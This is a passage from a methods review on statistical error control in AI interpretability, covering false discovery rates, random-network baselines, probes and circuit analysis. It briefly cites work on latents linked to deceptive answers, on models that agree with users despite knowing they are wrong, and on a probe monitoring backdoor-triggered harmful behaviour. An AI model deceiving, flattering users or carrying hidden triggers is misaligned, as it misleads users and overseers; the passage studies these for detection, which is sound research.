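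Averages can mislead in the same way when researchers check the attributions themselves. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests whether scores from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among features, match the effects of intervening on SAE latents. The main score is an average over 2,000 examples. The paper notes that such an average can hide errors on individual examples, or show agreement that doesn't hold example by example, so it also compares scores and effects separately for each of 100 examples.

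The same study ran more than 30 tests and found two p-values below 0.05, about as many as we would expect by chance if every null were true. It applies BH optionally, with a separate family for each claim, such as the eight tests of one configuration. This is sensible for a reader who cares about one configuration, but it doesn't protect a reader who picks the best of all the configurations.

A q-value in an attribution study may concern the overall quality of the attributions rather than any individual attribution. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) uses BH when comparing the quality of attributions with and without an SAE in three clinical groups. In patients with mild cognitive impairment, one quality measure fell from 21.576 to 20.672 with the SAE, with a q-value of 0.000000039. This is strong evidence that the measure changed, but not that any particular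 word or feature affected the model's classification.

Only Guo and colleagues set a separate FDR target for each of several behaviours, as the next table shows.

| Study | Family | Null hypothesis | Error control | Results by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkhbayar | 512 latents | The latent adds nothing about sentiment beyond the other latents | FDR 0.1 | One behaviour, 129 latents |
| Guo and colleagues, selection | Active latents in one task | The latent has no importance for predicting the answer's probability | FDR 0.05 per task | Totals by model, and 39 latents for one task |
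| Guo and colleagues, later tests | All latent–task pairs in one model | The probe's prediction equals the estimated effect | FDR 0.05 per model | Totals by model |
| *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* | 18 combinations of model and intervention | The intervention has no effect | q-value below 0.05 | Every combination |
| Shi and colleagues | Links in one circuit | The link matters | Bonferroni within the circuit | Pass or fail for each of six circuits |
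| Asiaee | One claim about a circuit | None; the method gives an interval | 95 per cent confidence per claim | One task, five circuits |
| *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* | Tests for one claim, such as eight for a configuration | Attributions do not match the effects of interventions | Optional BH | Corrected counts by claim |

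## Which errors would remain in an interpretability report even with local control?

In the comparison of honest and deceptive answers, a finding is false only if the latent is equally active on both. Suppose 100 latents differ in activity, but the model's answers depend on none of them. The FDP is 0, yet a report that describes them as the latents the model uses to deceive is wrong about all 100. Local control can't prevent this, because it bounds the same kind of error as global control, but within a smaller family. BH had this problem in the graph simulations, where it found real associations that weren't direct links.

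### Sentiment in an untrained network

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain locations that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of locations tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces this result in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The study gave the model random weights and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. At each layer, the study averaged the activations over each sentence and computed the principal components of these averages, the directions in which they vary most. Several components correlated with the sentiment of the reviews at p < 0.05. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, although the network had never been trained.

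According to the study, which deliberately omitted a multiple-testing correction, Bonferroni or BH would probably remove these weak correlations. Some of them could pass the correction with a larger sample. Even a random network gives each word its own pattern of activations, so the average over a sentence contains information about which words are in it, and "terrible" is more common in negative reviews. Some of the correlations may therefore be real. A correlation of 0.12 has a p-value of about 0.04 with 300 sentences, but below one in a billion with 3,000. BH would then report it, and the finding would be true, because the null hypothesis is only that the activations are unrelated to sentiment.

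Comparing a probe with one trained on random labels doesn't solve this problem either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends making this comparison and reporting the difference in accuracy, known as selectivity. Selectivity shows whether a probe is merely fitting noise. But a probe on the random BERT can still have positive selectivity, because the words in a review predict its real label and not a random one.

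### Testing against random networks

A more informative comparison applies the whole analysis to many copies of the network with random weights. If the score is a probe's accuracy, the p-value is

(1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + random networks).

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 random networks in each of three probing experiments. In the first, probes predicted sentiment from BERT's activations on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random networks. At a cutoff of 0.05, this means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well at each layer. Trained BERT may still compute something about sentiment, since its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers.

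In the second experiment, which involved predicting parts of speech in 500 sentences, only the middle layers did better than the random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already present in each word's identity.

The third predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The random networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input. Those embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, and the activations after the random layers explained about 38 per cent. The final layers of the trained model did significantly better than the random layers, so training had added some spatial information beyond the embeddings.

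What the test can show depends on what we randomise. Randomising all of BERT measures what training contributed, while randomising everything in Pythia except the embeddings measures what the later layers contributed. Rotating the activations at random takes less compute than either, but would be useless for an ordinary linear probe, because rotating the probe's direction to match could give the same accuracy.

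Testing many hypotheses this way takes many random networks. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. In a neighbourhood of 200 tests, BH at 0.1 would then give either no findings or at least 20. For BH to give a single finding, that finding's p-value must be at most 0.0005, which takes at least 1,999 random networks.

SAE latents are harder to test because a latent from the trained network has no obvious counterpart in a random one, but researchers can still compare whole SAEs. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) does this for Pythia models of many sizes, using automatic interpretability scores, which measure how well a written description of a latent predicts its activity. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random networks, so a clear description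 of a latent is not evidence that the network learned anything.

*SAEBench* (2025) found that SAEs from a trained model did significantly better than those from a random model on most measures that use labelled data. Probes applied directly to the activations reached 94 per cent accuracy in the trained model and 84 per cent in the random one. A study that reported 84 per cent without this comparison could easily attribute the result to training, even though the input words already provide the information needed to reach it.

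### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail. Local control addresses only part of one.

| Failure | Example | Effect of local control |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A chance correlation, or a result that changes with the random seed | Limits false findings from testing many hypotheses, but not instability across seeds or settings |
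| Misspecification | Even the best linear explanation fits a nonlinear computation poorly | None |
| Non-identifiability | Two incompatible circuits explain a behaviour equally well | None |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can predict sentiment, and the report claims that the network computes it | None, unless the null matches the claim |

Local control covers little of the estimation error because the p-values usually describe variation in the data for one fixed SAE or probe. If researchers retrain the SAE with another seed, they may get different latents, and the first SAE's q-values don't include that uncertainty. For misspecification, the paper recommends reporting how much error remains under the best explanation of the chosen type. A list of significant latents doesn't show this, since each latent can have a real association even if together they explain very little.

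Comparing a trained network with a random one reveals many cases where a measurement doesn't support the claim based on it, as with the sentiment probe. But the comparison doesn't show whether the trained network uses the information the probe detects. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing the output.

### From activity to use

If two latents, A and B, always have the same activity and the model's output depends only on B, then every statistic computed from the activity and the output is identical for both. Any test that selects B therefore also selects A, even though changing A alone has no effect on the output. Guo and colleagues proved a general version of this. An intervention can push the activations into combinations that ordinary prompts never produce, so in general no amount of data from those prompts determines the size or even the sign of the intervention's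 effect.

Their experiments found a large gap even after local control, which they applied by selecting latents with BH at 0.05 separately for each task. For each selected latent, they compared two predictions of the effect of changing it. One came from a linear probe fitted to the latent's activity and the model's output. The other came from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in the activations. In the median case, the gradient's prediction was 2.8 to 4.6 per cent as large as the probe's, depending on the model.

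When Guo and colleagues removed single latents, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases where there was one, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe. The probe's figure is lower than guessing would give partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe used only the last position in the prompt, and many of the latents were active only at earlier positions.

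Noise in the probe estimates explains some of the individual gaps, but not the overall pattern. The difference between the two predictions was significant for only 227 of the 756 combinations of latent and task. But in 20,000 simulations per model, with noise as the only cause of the gaps, the median ratio was never as low as the observed one.

These results show that the strength of a latent's association is a poor guide to the size of its effect, not that the selected latents have no effect. For example, 39 latents were selected in Gemma-2-9B for naming a country's main language. On a prompt about Turkey, removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards because it showed a contrast, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

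*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* estimates how often an association comes with a specific effect. The study trained SAEs on two layers of each of two Pythia models and matched each latent with the next word most over-represented when the latent was active. It accepted a latent if that word was more than four times as common as usual. This rule rejected all 16 artificial control latents, such as random directions.

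The study then removed accepted latents on new text and checked whether predictions of the matched word got worse by more than other predictions did. This happened for 45 per cent of the 405 latents it could evaluate, compared with 0.5 per cent of control latents with similar activity. The association was therefore evidence that the model uses a latent to predict the matched word, but the removal test supported that conclusion for less than half of the latents. The true share of latents used this way could be higher, because the test can miss small effects and other parts of the network may compensate for a removed latent.

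### Several circuits for one behaviour

Interventions can also support more than one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test a proposed circuit, researchers set every unit outside it to 0 and check whether the output stays the same. A circuit passes if it contains A, B, or both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't leave a single explanation, because A alone and B alone are the same size.

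Further interventions can settle this case. If we force A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units predicts every such result. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the possible circuits.

The meaning of an FDR therefore depends on which null is tested. If the null is that removing a unit on its own changes nothing, it is true for both A and B, so a report that lists both has an FDP of 1. The same report has an FDP of 0 if the null is that forcing a unit to 1 changes nothing, because that is false for both.

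Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in their 75 copying circuits from Pythia models. To test whether models copy rare and common words through different circuits, they extracted three circuits per model from each of four bands of word frequency, and three from a mixture of all the bands.

Circuits from the same band shared slightly more links than circuits from different bands. The difference in overlap was 0.013 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero in all five models, so the circuits for rare and common words differ by the usual statistical standard.

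The circuits for different bands don't appear to do different things. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added the links found for only one band to a core shared by all the circuits, accuracy on the other bands improved 81 to 97 per cent as much as accuracy on that band. In the largest model, repeated extractions from one band had as few as 21 per cent of their links in common, yet the circuits worked about equally well on each other's test data. The difference in overlap is real, but it concerns which links the search selects, and a report would be wrong to present it as a difference in how the model copies words.

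Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small models to follow two different rules, and the tests detected the differences in both links and functions. In the Pythia models, the tests could still have missed advantages of less than about one to three percentage points. The tests examined links between whole components, so individual latents could still be specialised.

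Lenient scoring can hide how incomplete a circuit is. Many studies keep every outgoing link from any component in the circuit, including links the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points. A claim about a particular set of links requires a test that keeps only those links.

### What error control still contributes

Barez and colleagues propose six standards for studies that use probes:

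1. Compare the probe with one trained on random labels.
2. Use the simplest probe that works.
3. Test whether the information affects the model's behaviour.
4. Report the trend across layers as well as the best layer.
5. Distinguish information that is present from information that the model uses.
6. Check that the result is stable across random seeds and splits of the data.

Amnesic probing is one way to meet the third standard. It removes the part of the activations along the probe's direction and measures how the model's behaviour changes. A change can be misleading if the removal also damages other information. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may still use the probed information, since another part of the network may hold a copy.

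Some reports don't need this step. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that detects when a hidden trigger has activated harmful behaviour in a model. It separates triggered from normal inputs almost perfectly. Such a monitor only has to detect the behaviour, so an association is enough.

None of the six standards corrects for multiple tests, so a study of thousands of latents still needs a correction. Enkhbayar argues that without one, most of the latents that appear linked to a behaviour may be false findings. Suppose that 100 of 16,000 latents are truly associated with a behaviour, the model uses 45 of them, and every analysis detects all 100.

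| Analysis | Latents reported | Truly associated | Used by the model | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected tests at 0.05 | 895 | 100 | 45 | 5% |
| 10 per cent of findings false | 111 | 100 | 45 | 41% |
| 1 per cent of findings false | 101 | 100 | 45 | 45% |

The correction makes the list about eight times as reliable for identifying latents that the model uses. Once the share of false findings is down to 10 per cent, a stricter target adds very little, because most of the remaining errors are real associations with latents that the model doesn't use. The 45 per cent figure comes from the Pythia experiment and could be quite different for another model or behaviour.

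Intervention results need error control too. In that experiment, a latent counted as supported if its test statistic exceeded 1.96, which happens by chance about 2.5 per cent of the time. If none of the 405 latents had a specific effect, about ten would still pass. Ten chance passes matter little when about 180 latents pass, but all ten could concern the same group of words. Asiaee points out that the result also depends on how researchers intervene, since a circuit that survives swapping a tenth of its units may fail when they swap half.

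Researchers could select latents by their activity and then test interventions on new prompts. If they treat the selected latents for one behaviour as a family, a valid BH analysis at level 0.1 limits the expected share of reported latents whose removal has no effect to at most 10%, which is much closer to what a reader wants to know.

The null of no effect is still too easy to reject. Removing almost any latent that is sometimes active will change the output slightly, so with enough prompts BH could report thousands of latents with no false findings. A better null is that the effect is smaller than a stated minimum, such as a change of one percentage point in the probability of the answer. Even then, removing latents one at a time would miss both units in the example with A and B, because the network works equally well when only one of them is removed.
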